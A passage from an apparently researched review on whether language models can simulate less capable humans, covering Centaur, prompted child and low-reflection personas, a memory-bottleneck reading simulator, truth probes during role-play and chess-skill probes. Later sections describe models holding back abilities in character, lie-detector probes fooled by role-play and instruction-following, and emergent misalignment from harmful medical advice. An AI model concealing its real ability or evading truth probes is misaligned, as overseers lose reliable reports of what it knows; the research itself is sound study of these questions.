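It also did well on some experiments it had not trained on. One was a new version of the two-step task, a well-known test of how people learn. In the usual story, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each ship flies to its usual planet 70% of the time and to the other planet otherwise. There the participant picks one of two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Suppose a ship makes its rare flight and the participant finds treasure. Someone who repeats whatever worked will take the same ship again, while someone who plans ahead will take the other ship, because it usually goes to the planet where the treasure was. The choices in this task therefore reveal something about the procedure behind them.

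Centaur was trained on a version of the task with a story about spaceships. When the story was changed to magic carpets, it still predicted people's choices better than Llama or a specialised model did. When Centaur played the task by itself, some runs looked like repetition, some like planning and some like a mixture, as with people.

Binz and colleagues infer that a single model can capture human behaviour across many kinds of task. They say the next step is to turn Centaur into a unified theory of cognition. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) note in *Not Even Wrong* that an earlier version of the paper made the stronger claim that Centaur was the first true unified model of human cognition.

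Centaur did about as well as the original Llama on general machine-learning benchmarks, and better on some, so training it to choose like a participant had not removed its abilities on other tasks. This finding matters more for cognitive level than it did for that debate.

### Prediction with and without a record

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simple game. A player chooses repeatedly between two options, one of which pays out more often, and halfway through the game their payout rates swap. Someone who always predicts that the player will repeat their last choice will usually be right. But a player who followed that rule would keep choosing the same option forever, even after the swap.

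When Centaur played this game using its own earlier choices, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never adapted. The original Llama predicted choices less accurately but adapted more. The comparison data for this game came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from people, so the result doesn't directly show a departure from human behaviour.

Namazova and colleagues' evidence from a task with human data is harder to dismiss. In the horizon task, people try less rewarding options more often when they have more turns left to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur failed to reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported that, on the same task, Centaur explored about as much as people did and earned a similar average score (54.1, compared with 52.8 for people). The two teams disagree about exploration, but the scores are compatible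 with both results because players can earn the same total with different patterns of choice.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) offers some evidence in Centaur's favour. The study used Centaur to simulate 25 participants for each of fifty experiments, and tested theories developed from such data on ten experiments with people. It reports that theories from simulated data can generalise to humans. A simulated participant can evidently be useful to psychologists without working as a person does.

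### Whether Centaur uses the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting statistical regularities in the answers. For example, people's successive choices are correlated, so a model can do well by learning when people tend to repeat a choice or switch. Liu and Ding removed the instructions from the four tasks on which Centaur did best, and it still beat the specialised models on all four. When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur beat the specialised models on two.

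Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. Centaur didn't follow the order and again beat the specialised models on all four tasks. They conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions.

The test with the false order to always answer J is weaker evidence against Centaur than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict a participant's choices, and its input shows that the participant has not answered J every time. A person asked to predict the next choice would ignore the order too. The tests without instructions are better evidence because they show how much of the fit doesn't depend on knowing the task. But Centaur did best with the original text in every task, so it made some use of that text.

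In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, took a similar view: the critics had tested too few tasks to refute the research programme, Burr thought, but had done enough to shift the burden of proof. Centaur's developers did not answer the outlet's questions before publication.

### Scoring the mechanism

Other critics, Orr and colleagues, would object to Centaur even if it predicted people perfectly, because they argue that a theory of the mind has to rule some things out. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but a network like Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the real one if the data contained it. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur predicted people's choices in economic games with 64% accuracy, compared with 35% for an artificial player's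 choices. This shows that the trained model has learned something specific to people, but it doesn't answer Orr and colleagues' objection that the same design could have learned almost any pattern.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, try to measure the gap between performance and mechanism. Their framework takes its name from the people who fought the centaurs in Greek myth. They call it an ascription fallacy to conclude from human-level results that a system has the human competence behind them. To score a model's cognitive plausibility, they combine its structural likeness to human cognition (S), the breadth of its abilities (G) and how well its performance matches people's (M):

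P = 0.5·S + 0.25·G + 0.25·M

Centaur's score on the two-step task is 0.5(0.17) + 0.25(0.37) + 0.25(0.96), or about 0.42. Its match in performance is nearly perfect, but its structural score is very low because it meets only one of four requirements, keeping information available between a choice and its reward. It fails the others because its parameters don't change as it plays, its memory isn't limited the way a human's is, and it has no explicit mechanism for working out where each ship is likely to go.

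The last judgment is open to challenge because Da Pelo and colleagues base it on the network's general design and not on a search inside it. The Anthropic team found a mechanism for adding two-digit numbers in Claude that nobody had designed. A network could likewise develop a way to keep a running estimate of each alien's generosity in its internal activity, without changing any parameters as it does so. The low score therefore depends heavily on what Da Pelo and colleagues counted as a mechanism.

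They also tried to match Centaur's performance with ordinary language models that had no training on human choices, using software to supply information about the task's rewards. The best of these models scored 0.54 on the same kind of measure as before, where lower is better, close to Centaur's 0.51. But when the researchers withheld the reward information for the current trial, two of the models worsened to 0.67 and 0.69, close to chance. The near-match therefore depended on the supplied reward information, so it is weak evidence that Centaur's result was easy to get.

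### Evidence of resemblance

Some findings do suggest that models and people have more in common than their answers. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, and it worked better than Llama's. Training on choices alone had apparently improved the predictions. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this is only a correlation, which could arise because the person and the model were doing the same task.

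The Anthropic team found a more direct resemblance to human reasoning in a medical example. It gave Claude a description of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. Claude answered disturbed vision. The description never named pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features representing it became active and led to that answer. When the team suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, a question that fits a disease of the bile ducts or gallbladder. At a fairly coarse level, the model followed a route that a doctor might well take, from symptoms to a likely diagnosis and then to a test of it.

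People take longer to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are close together, and longer for 8 and 9 than for 2 and 3. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, cite work that found both effects in language models too. Such studies use the distance between a model's internal representations of two numbers in place of response time. Shah and colleagues warn that the results can change with the layer of the network that researchers examine, and that this distance is not guaranteed to mean anything psychologically.

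Response times pose a similar problem for Centaur. People are slower when they are less certain, and Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took to make it. Da Pelo and colleagues point out that this uncertainty is calculated from the same probabilities that already fit people's choices, and that the time Centaur itself takes depends on the hardware. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that in tests by Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, Centaur's reaction times and short-term memory both differed considerably from people's.

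### What mistakes and unfamiliar tasks reveal

In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) measured how often equal scores hide such differences. They gave 30 short tasks to 97 people and to AI agents built on three leading models of 2025. On 13 tasks, the scores of people and agents did not differ significantly. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell people from agents and measured it on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On those 13 tasks, it reached only 0.55 when given just the scores, but 0.88 when given details of how each player had done the task, such as whether they changed their choice after a loss or which items in a list they forgot.

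Three of the four authors work for Proof of Human, a company that presumably has an interest in telling people from machines. The agents also worked from screenshots and sent commands to software that clicked for them, which may explain some of the differences. Even so, the result shows that participants with the same score can differ a lot in ways anyone can observe without looking inside the network. Under the behavioural standard, all of these differences can count as behaviour.

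Computing an answer differently does not necessarily mean having a different cognitive level, since a decimal and a binary cash register add equally well. A difference in errors matters more when it predicts where one system will fail and the other won't, as when GPT-4 counts 30 letters correctly but fails at 29.

In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, a participant must work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. People sometimes stick with the old rule or lose track of the right one. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur, which had no training on this test, made substantially more of both mistakes than people did. Here, differing from people did lower Centaur's level, because it got fewer cards right.

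Rmus and colleagues tested whether training could remove such differences. They used card sorting and two other tasks, and measured how many standard deviations a model's average was from the human average. The leading agents were between 1.07 and 1.65 away, and Centaur was 0.44 away. Training other models on people's individual choices in the tasks brought the distance to 0.40, and also penalising every departure from the human pattern of play reduced it to 0.22.

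On tasks outside their training, the same two methods left the models 0.62 and 0.66 away, so the extra training on human patterns no longer gave an advantage. Someone who trained a simulated pupil on children's subtraction mistakes could therefore get one that subtracts much like a child and still have little idea how it would handle fractions.

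## Whether characters perform at the level they are given

Most people who want a simulated child write a prompt that gives an age or a level, rather than training a model on children's mistakes, and hope that the answers match. Researchers have been testing this approach since 2023, and the early results were more encouraging than most of the recent ones.

### Simulated children in 2023 and 2024

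In 2023, Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, had Vicuna-13B, a fairly small open model, play a gambling game as a person aged 2, 4, 7, 13 or 20. Each game offered two slot machines and lasted ten turns. The prompt listed what each machine had paid so far and asked which one the model would choose if it were, say, a four-year-old. The researchers then fitted the choices with

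P(machine 1) = Φ(β₁V + β₂U)

V is how much better machine 1 looks than machine 2 based on past payouts, U is how much more uncertain its value is, and Φ turns the sum into a probability. A player with a large β₁ takes the machine that looks better, and a player with a large β₂ tries the one it knows less about. As the stated age rose, the model explored less, exploited more and won more points. Salewski and colleagues think this matches how exploration develops in people.

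The same researchers found that characters who were experts in an exam question's subject answered better than characters who were experts in something else. So a few words in a prompt could change performance, at least in a model of that size. But a character needs to do little more than choose at random slightly more often to do worse at the slot machines, and a trend in the right direction doesn't show that the simulated four-year-old won the same amount as a real one would.

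Milička and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities*, used a better-known test of childhood thinking, the false-belief task. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play the parts of 1,296 children aged one to six on two kinds of task. In one, somebody puts an object away and leaves, somebody else moves it, and the child has to say where the first person will look. In the other, a container holds something unexpected, and the child has to say what a person who hasn't opened it will think is inside. Young children tend to answer with what they themselves know to be true.

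As the simulated child's age increased, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered correctly more often and used more complex language. GPT-4 generally followed the curve for real children more closely than GPT-3.5, but it was too accurate under some conditions, notably when the prompt included text from a corpus. Milička and colleagues concluded that language models can hold back their abilities in order to fit a character.

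### Near-perfect fifth-graders

The Norwegian reading test gave a much worse result. GPT-5.4, prompted as a fifth-grader, got 97.4% of the questions right and Gemini-3.7-Flash got 98.5%, while the real pupils got 68.7%. Balog and Bakken had 71,789 answers from children, about 30 from each. They matched every pupil in the comparison group with a simulated pupil that answered the same questions, so an easier selection of texts can't explain the gap. The English instructions can't explain it either, since two of the models still scored above 96% when the whole prompt was in Norwegian.

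An average also hides how much pupils differ from one another. The children's scores were widely spread, whereas the models' scores piled up near the top. To measure this, Balog and Bakken used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions, P and Q, with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The sums run over bands of scores. The divergence is 0 if the two groups have the same share of members in every band, and 1 if no band contains members of both. Suppose 20% of real pupils score below 50, 70% score between 50 and 90, and 10% score above 90. If every simulated pupil scores above 90, the divergence is about 0.76. If 80% of a group of guessers score below 50 and the rest score between 50 and 90, their divergence from the real pupils is only about 0.30.

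Something similar happened with the real data. The divergence between the two halves of the real pupils was 0.006. For the six models it ranged from 0.634 to 0.773, and for a program that guessed at random it was lower, at 0.518. Balog and Bakken call this a paradox, because the program can't read. Its average, 37.8%, was further from the pupils' average than any model's was.

Each guesser answers only about 30 questions, so luck spreads the guessers' scores enough that they overlap with those of the weaker pupils. The models' scores overlap with hardly anyone's, and the measure doesn't reflect how far apart scores are once they fall in different bands. The guesser's lower figure therefore doesn't show that it works more like a child.

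Across questions, the guesser's success rates also correlated more strongly with the children's (0.41) than the prompted models' did (0.24 to 0.33). This is presumably an effect of question format, since both children and guessers usually fail questions that require ticking exactly the right set of boxes.

Balog and Bakken also asked two models directly for a lower score, telling them to play a below-average reader who gets about two questions in three right. The request failed with Llama-3.3-70B, which stayed at about 96%, but largely succeeded with Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, which came within about 7 percentage points of the pupils' average.

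### Five levels of reflection

A reading test score shows little about why an answer was wrong. In *Imperfectly Imperfect*, Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026) chose questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. One asks how many cubic feet of dirt are in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people multiply and say 27, though a hole contains no dirt. Psychologists call the tempting answer a lure and use such questions to measure cognitive reflection, the tendency to check one's first thought.

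A group of 473 adults took two four-question tests. One was already published. The other was new, and nobody had published people's answers to it when the study's main models were trained. The models then played adults with a stated age, personality and level of reflection from 0 to 4.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 played 471 characters in each of four runs, and all 15,072 answers were correct, including those from characters at level 0. Fewer than a tenth of the people got full marks. Yet the model could describe a character's mind quite accurately. On a questionnaire about how much they enjoy hard thinking, its characters' answers closely followed the trait in their profiles. Interviewing the characters about their thinking would therefore have shown the variety specified in the prompts, even though their test answers showed none.

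The model could write wrong answers. When Weatherhead and colleagues also told it that a plausible wrong answer counts as good role-play, 50 of 100 characters at the two lowest levels gave at least one lure, though lures still made up only about 10% of the answers. Milička and colleagues warn that a researcher may report that a model can't do something before somebody finds a prompt that works. A better prompt may also get a model to play a weak character where earlier prompts failed.

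Claude Sonnet 5 matched people far better on average, but few of its characters resembled a person. On the published test it chose the lure 33.3% of the time, the same as the human rate adjusted for people who had seen the questions before. But half of its characters got everything right, and most of the others got nearly everything wrong. Only 20% got two or three questions right, compared with 73% of people. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.36 in people. The level in the prompt seems to have worked rather like a switch, making characters get nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong.

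Two models gave more lures when they were allowed to think before answering. This is surprising because in people the lure comes to mind first, and further thought removes it. On a smaller panel of 150 characters, Claude Sonnet 5 gave lures in 17.3% of its answers with thinking on and 2.3% with it off. For DeepSeek V4-Pro the figures were 12.7% and 1.1%. Perhaps these models use the extra steps to work out what a person like the character would say, in which case their lures come from more reasoning. This is an inference from the answers, and only evidence from inside the network could confirm it. It also can't be true of every model, since Gemini 3.5 Flash gave lures in 21.3% of its answers with thinking at its lowest setting.

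Claude Fable 5 matched people most closely, though Weatherhead and colleagues ran it only on the same small panel. It gave lures in 32.0% of its answers on the published test and 40.3% on the new one, compared with 33.3% and 41.1% for people. GPT-5.6 Sol gave one lure in 2,400 answers. A claim that language models can or can't play a less reflective person therefore means little unless it names the model and its settings.

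### Keeping to a preference and keeping to a limit

*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that the models are just bad at staying in character. Its 2,460 tasks test whether a trait in a long profile affects what a model does when nobody mentions the trait. For example, a vegan character orders dinner from a website, and a program checks the order for animal products. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 84.7% of the tasks.

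A simulated child has to fail at things the model can do, whereas simulating a character's tastes, such as having it order a chickpea curry, doesn't require the model to perform worse at anything. Huang and colleagues use the term "capability intrusion" for cases where a character shows abilities it shouldn't have, such as a primary school pupil who spontaneously solves formal algebra. They attribute this to the model's inability to suppress what it has learned, not to weak reasoning. However, they mention it only in their discussion and don't report how often it happens. Their scores are mainly evidence about tastes, habits and values.

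They do have evidence that success in one setting may not carry over to another. They matched 140 scenarios across a questionnaire, a chat, a website and a desktop program. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80% and 89% of them in each setting, but only 64% in all four. If a character's diet can depend on whether it is filling in a form or using a website, an examiner who has tested its reading level with multiple-choice questions should be careful about assuming the same level in conversation.

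Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, examined whether a model's size affects how much a persona changes its abilities. They found neurons associated with a personality trait, such as extraversion, and strengthened or suppressed them while the model ran, instead of using prompts. In the Qwen2.5 family, the effect on reasoning and mathematics was largest in the model with 7 billion parameters and almost indistinguishable from noise in the one with 14 billion. The effect on following instructions remained strong at every size.

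Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models develop reasoning that a persona hardly disturbs. This would fit the reading test, where the more capable models were generally further from the children. But their personas had personality traits and no assigned level of ability, and 14 billion parameters is small for a current model. The lower scores also may not reflect the character's ability. On one set of reasoning problems, all ten personas, including the high and low versions of each trait, made models of 7 to 9 billion parameters do worse. It is hard to see why extraverts and introverts should both reason worse than a model with no persona, so the steering may have interfered with the computation.

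### Why the early results looked better

Nobody has given the 2023 and 2026 models the same test, so any explanation of why the simulated toddlers and the simulated fifth-graders differ is partly guesswork.

Some of it probably comes from what counted as success. Milička and colleagues looked for scores that rose with age in roughly the way children's do. Simulated pupils of 8, 10 and 12 who scored 95%, 97% and 99% on the reading test would also improve with age, but they would still score very differently from Norwegian schoolchildren.

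The tasks also probably differ in how much has been written about children's mistakes on them. False-belief tests are among the best-known experiments in child psychology, and many published texts describe the wrong answer younger children give and the age at which they stop giving it. A model could have learnt from those texts which mistake a three-year-old would make. Its training data is unlikely to include which questions on a particular Norwegian text ten-year-olds get wrong. The reflection tests only partly support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the human lure rate on the published test and fell well short of it on the new one, with 25.5% against 41.1% for humans, but Claude Fable 5 came close to the human rate on both.

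The word "typical" in the fifth-grader's prompt may also have raised the simulated pupil's score. If 69 pupils in a hundred answer a question correctly, the typical answer is the correct one. A model that always gives the typical answer will therefore be right nearly every time, although a typical pupil is not. On a false-belief task, a three-year-old's typical answer is wrong, so the same habit could make a simulated three-year-old convincing and a simulated ten-year-old unrealistically accurate.

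Balog and Bakken did leave some room for chance. They drew answers at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes likely answers somewhat likelier than the network's own probabilities. Suppose that a network gave the correct answer to a true-or-false question a probability of 0.69, the right figure for a pupil. The share of correct answers would then be

0.69^(1/0.7) / (0.69^(1/0.7) + 0.31^(1/0.7)) ≈ 0.76

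This is too high, but far below 97%. So most of the error must come from the models themselves, which assigned the correct answers much more probability than a real child's record justifies.

Post-training is the most obvious possible cause, since developers reward models for correct answers. Weatherhead and colleagues cite earlier research in which humanlike intuitive errors disappeared from later OpenAI models, and they mention training for reasoning as one possible cause of their own results, though they didn't test this. Newer models aren't always worse at playing weak characters, since Claude Sonnet 5 gave many lures where Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave none.

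### A memory for four facts

In the second half of their paper, Balog and Bakken take the text away from the model instead of asking it to act as if it had forgotten things. Their simulator draws on research showing that working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about, limits how well children understand what they read. Adults can hold about four items, and ten-year-olds four or fewer.

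A program first gives the model the text and prompts it to list a few facts without answering any questions. The program then deletes the text, gives the model only the list and a question, and prompts it to answer as a typical pupil would. In the version called single-pass reading, the model lists up to four facts before it gets the question. In targeted scanning, it gets the question first and lists up to two facts that seem relevant.

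One of the texts is about unusual New Year's traditions, and one question is about what colour of underwear to wear in Brazil to wish for love. A single-pass reader's four facts may all be about other countries, in which case it has to guess between yellow, red and green. A targeted scanner looks for Brazil and will probably copy out the sentence it needs.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The last column is the correlation between how often the simulated pupils and the real ones got each question right.

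| How the answers were produced | Gap from the pupils' average (percentage points) | Divergence of scores | Correlation across questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth-grader prompt | 27.9 | 0.679 | 0.24 |
| Prompt asking for about two-thirds correct | 27.7 | 0.661 | 0.22 |
| Fifth-grader prompt, with correct answers changed at random | 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.22 |
| Four facts, listed before the question | 3.7 | 0.093 | 0.30 |
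| Four facts, drawn at random from twelve | 0.4 | 0.084 | 0.30 |
| Two facts, listed after the question | 23.8 | 0.475 | 0.46 |
| The other half of the real pupils | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.90 |

Single-pass reading brought every model much closer to the children's scores. GPT-5.4's divergence fell from 0.732 to 0.188 and Gemini-3.7-Flash's from 0.773 to 0.120. The smaller Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite came closest, at 0.086. Balog and Bakken took the limit of four from psychology rather than tuning it to fit the pupils' answers, which makes the improvement more impressive.

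The score distribution is still weak evidence for the memory theory, because spoiling correct answers at random produced one that was almost as good. The questions the simulated pupils missed are better evidence. The correlation with the children's ranking of question difficulty was 0.07 for Llama's randomly spoiled answers and 0.30 for its single-pass reading. But on Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, just asking for about two-thirds correct gave 0.32, slightly more than either version of the simulator. Another group of real children reached 0.85.

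Targeted scanning did not lower the scores much. With two facts in memory, Llama still got about 92% right and Gemini-3.7-Flash about 97%. Limiting memory evidently doesn't produce poor reading when a very good reader chooses what to store.

### Whether the bottleneck works like a child

Described coarsely, the simulator and a child both read a text, retain a little of it and answer from what is left, but they carry out these steps differently. A child may remember an irrelevant detail, miss the point or get a fact wrong, whereas the simulator uses a capable model to read the whole text, pick out the important facts and paraphrase them accurately. Balog and Bakken acknowledge the difference. They claim only that restricting the amount of information makes the scores more realistic, not that their simulator reads or remembers as a child does.

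The study's control supports the modest claim. Four facts drawn at random from a list of twelve worked about as well as the four that the model considered most important, so the result depended mainly on how much the program took away. In addition, 668 of the 750 questions only require the reader to find a piece of information. A small working memory should cause most trouble when a reader has to combine facts from different places. On these questions, the simulated pupil can fail because the necessary fact isn't on its list, so it may get the same mark as a child for a different reason.

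By the mechanistic standard, the bottleneck doesn't give the character a child's reading level. Conjecture's Cognitive Emulation, which aimed for humanlike steps throughout, would have required far more. But unlike the fifth-grader prompt, the bottleneck removes the text before the character answers, and no reward or announcement that the game is over can bring it back. The limit on access to the text's content is therefore built in, as it would be for a model that could no longer see the older digits in a list.

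Even that limit has gaps. The number four is given to the model as an instruction, and the model could pack several facts into one sentence. A model that has read about Brazilian customs elsewhere may not need the text at all. The program removes only the text, so the network that answers keeps its general knowledge and its ability to reason. If a user asks the simulated fifth-grader to solve an equation, the bottleneck does not prevent the network from solving it.

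## What the model represents while it plays someone who knows less

Unlike Balog and Bakken's program, a prompt does not delete any of the model's knowledge. A model playing Aristotle will write that the Sun goes round the Earth, but the same model gives the modern answer when a user asks for it. The model may still represent the statement as false while it writes as Aristotle, in which case the character's ignorance is only in the output. Or playing Aristotle may change what the model represents as true. Researchers have tried to find out which happens by examining the model's internal activity, often with a tool called a truth probe.

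### How a truth probe works

As a network reads a statement, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. To make a truth probe, researchers give the network many simple statements that they know to be true or false, and record the activations at the last token of each one. They then fit a weighted sum,

s = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The fitting procedure chooses w and b so that true statements get high scores and false ones get low scores. The probe is useful only if it also sorts statements on topics that were not part of its training.

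Raw scores are hard to interpret, so researchers often rescale them:

z = (s − F) / (T − F)

The scale sets F, the average score of known falsehoods, to 0 and T, the average score of known truths, to 1. If F is −2 and T is 3, a statement with a raw score of −1.75 gets 0.05, which is a twentieth of the way from a typical falsehood to a typical truth. This isn't the same as the network giving the statement a 5% chance of being true.

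### Fifteen historical characters

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) applied truth probes to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B. Their 15 characters were ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as an Athenian chronicler. For each character, they had a language model write 120 false statements that the character would probably have believed. One of Darwin's was that an invisible "aether" transmits light waves. They also collected 120 false statements that the character would have rejected, on matching topics. A probe that tracks only truth should score both sets alike, whichever character the model is playing.

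They put the models into character in four ways. The two lightest were a prompt describing the character and a list of up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life that never named the character. They also fine-tuned the models on 300 in-character answers written by another model. The most thorough method, Open Character Training, starts from a short description of the character's voice and worldview. It trains the model to prefer answers that fit this description over its usual ones, then trains it on passages in which the character describes itself.

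For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment. Training these models on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case harmful medical advice, had made them misbehave much more broadly.

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested how firmly the models held to false claims. They wrote a claim into the model's side of a conversation and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

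| Training | Movement towards "true" | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning on in-character answers, Llama identified itself as the character 98.4% of the time, but the probe's scores for the character's false beliefs barely changed. They ended at 0.43, while truths that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. The probe can detect larger changes, as it did in the misaligned model.

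The figures for movement aren't strictly comparable. The 0.05 is a simple rise, but the 0.124 is how much more the character's false beliefs rose than the matched falsehoods did. The 0.124 also comes from layer 30, where the original probe could not separate true statements from false ones once they were in chat format. At layer 56, where it could, the gap was 0.201, compared with less than 0.04 for fine-tuning on in-character answers. The 0.28 comes from different statements, which deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

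The 56% covers a wider range of claims, including harmless ones such as K2 being the tallest mountain. The misaligned model defended these too, although the probe's readings for them barely changed. So a model can defend a claim without any sign that it has come to represent the claim as true.

Backing down in front of experts doesn't by itself prove disbelief, since a modest Victorian might do the same. But the fine-tuned characters defended 64.9% of the true statements from their own time and only 14.2% of the false ones. The real Darwin could not have known which accepted ideas later scientists would overturn, so he would probably have defended both kinds about equally.

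### Beliefs that fell less than other falsehoods

Playing a character lowered the probe scores of most statements, including true ones, but the scores of the character's false beliefs fell least. At layer 30, a prompt lowered the raw scores of these beliefs by 0.91 and those of the matched falsehoods by 1.88. The more reliable layer 56 showed a similar gap, and prompting produced a gap for all 15 characters.

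In Llama, some of this effect had little to do with the particular character. Facts about the right character's life produced a gap of 0.88 at layer 30, but facts about other characters' lives still produced a gap of 0.67, and neutral encyclopaedia-style facts produced one of 0.33. In Qwen, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap.

Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to distinguish claims a character would have believed from the matched falsehoods. It was right 95.2% of the time, and its direction in the network's activations was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's. So Llama represents whether a claim is true separately from whether someone of that period would have accepted it.

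### What the probes might be detecting

A truth probe may respond to something that usually accompanies truth, such as how plausible a statement sounds. The characters' false beliefs already scored about 0.38 on the rescaled measure before the fine-tuning, well above a typical falsehood, perhaps because the aether was once a respectable theory. Plausibility is less likely to explain the gap that appeared with role-play, since the two sets of falsehoods had scored nearly the same beforehand.

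Reading a claim also differs from making one. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly scored statements in the user's part of the conversation, though they report that moving the statements to the model's part made little difference. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instead used falsehoods that models had produced in character. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, answering both as themselves and as characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They kept only questions that the models answered correctly out of character.

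They then placed true and false answers after the same character prompt and measured how often a probe gave the true answer the higher score. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was only 0.61 with a truth probe much like Sturgeon and colleagues', compared with 0.5 for chance.

Many probes seemed to have learnt to detect whether an answer followed instructions. In one test, the prompt contains the question 7 + 6 and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one, 11, in square brackets. On such examples the plain truth probe scored 0.07, so it nearly always ranked the wrong answer that followed the instruction above the correct answer that didn't. This is a serious flaw for studying role-play, because a model told to play a flat-earther also follows its instructions by giving a false answer. The flaw could account for part of the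 gap in the historical study, since a claim that Darwin would have made fits an instruction to be Darwin.

Von Klinski and colleagues therefore trained a probe on additional examples in which the prompt instructs the model to give the wrong answer. This probe scored 0.976 on the same character test, so Llama's activations did contain the information needed to distinguish the flat-earther's falsehoods from the truth, even though the older probe had mostly failed to detect it.

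Results differ in longer conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind team gave Gemma 3 27B a conversation in which a model gradually claims spiritual powers and calls itself a god. They had trained their probe to cope with instructions to answer falsely, but it still reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, scoring false answers as factual. The model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero on these questions, but only from 99% to 95% on general science questions.

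The reversal doesn't seem to be permanent. When Lampinen and colleagues had the model argue both sides of whether it was conscious, the probe's readings flipped back and forth as it changed sides. They attribute this to role-play rather than a change in what the model knows or believes. In a long lesson, a probe might similarly stop classifying a simulated pupil's mistakes as false. The pupil still wouldn't have a built-in limit if a change of role could bring the correct answers back.

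### Weak play in chess

Truth probes concern what a model knows, but a ten-year-old both knows less and reasons less well than an adult. Reasoning skill is easier to study in chess, where players have ratings and software can grade every move.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained a small language model to predict the next character in written records of 16 million chess games. The records left out the players' ratings, but a probe on the model's activations distinguished weak players from strong ones with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. Karvonen then computed a direction for skill by subtracting the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games. Pushing the model's activations in the opposite direction lowered its win rate against a weak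 chess program from 69.6% to 11.9%.

Pushing towards skill helped most in games that started with 20 random moves, where the win rate rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the random moves had led the network to predict the game as if both players were weak. If so, it had been playing below its ability. In ordinary games, the same push raised the win rate by less than three percentage points, so there was much less unused skill to bring out.

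In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a network that predicts which move a human of a given rating would make, including mistakes. They chose positions where it predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones, then probed its activations for 172 features of the position, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, with almost no difference between ratings. When Maia-2 predicted that a beginner would leave a piece to be captured, its activations generally still encoded the threat to that piece.

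This information might have been present but useless for choosing a move. To test this, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into moves. At the lowest ratings, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Retraining can add ability as well as uncover it, so they also trained the layer on activations from the highest rating alone. It still chose the best move 80% of the time at the lowest ratings, which suggests that the activations behind the weak moves already contained most of the information needed to choose stronger ones.

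Jiao and colleagues used only positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a high rating, and trained a separate last layer for each of 71 features, so these figures don't show that the retrained network played well in general. A layer trained for one feature generally made play worse in positions that depended on other features. The features also describe only the current board, whereas a beginner's main weakness may be calculating several moves ahead.

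Even so, this is the best evidence that a character's lack of skill can appear only in the output. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models work the same way. A chess rating is also a much more precise setting than a prompt that says "fifth-grader".

### Correct working behind a pupil's mistake

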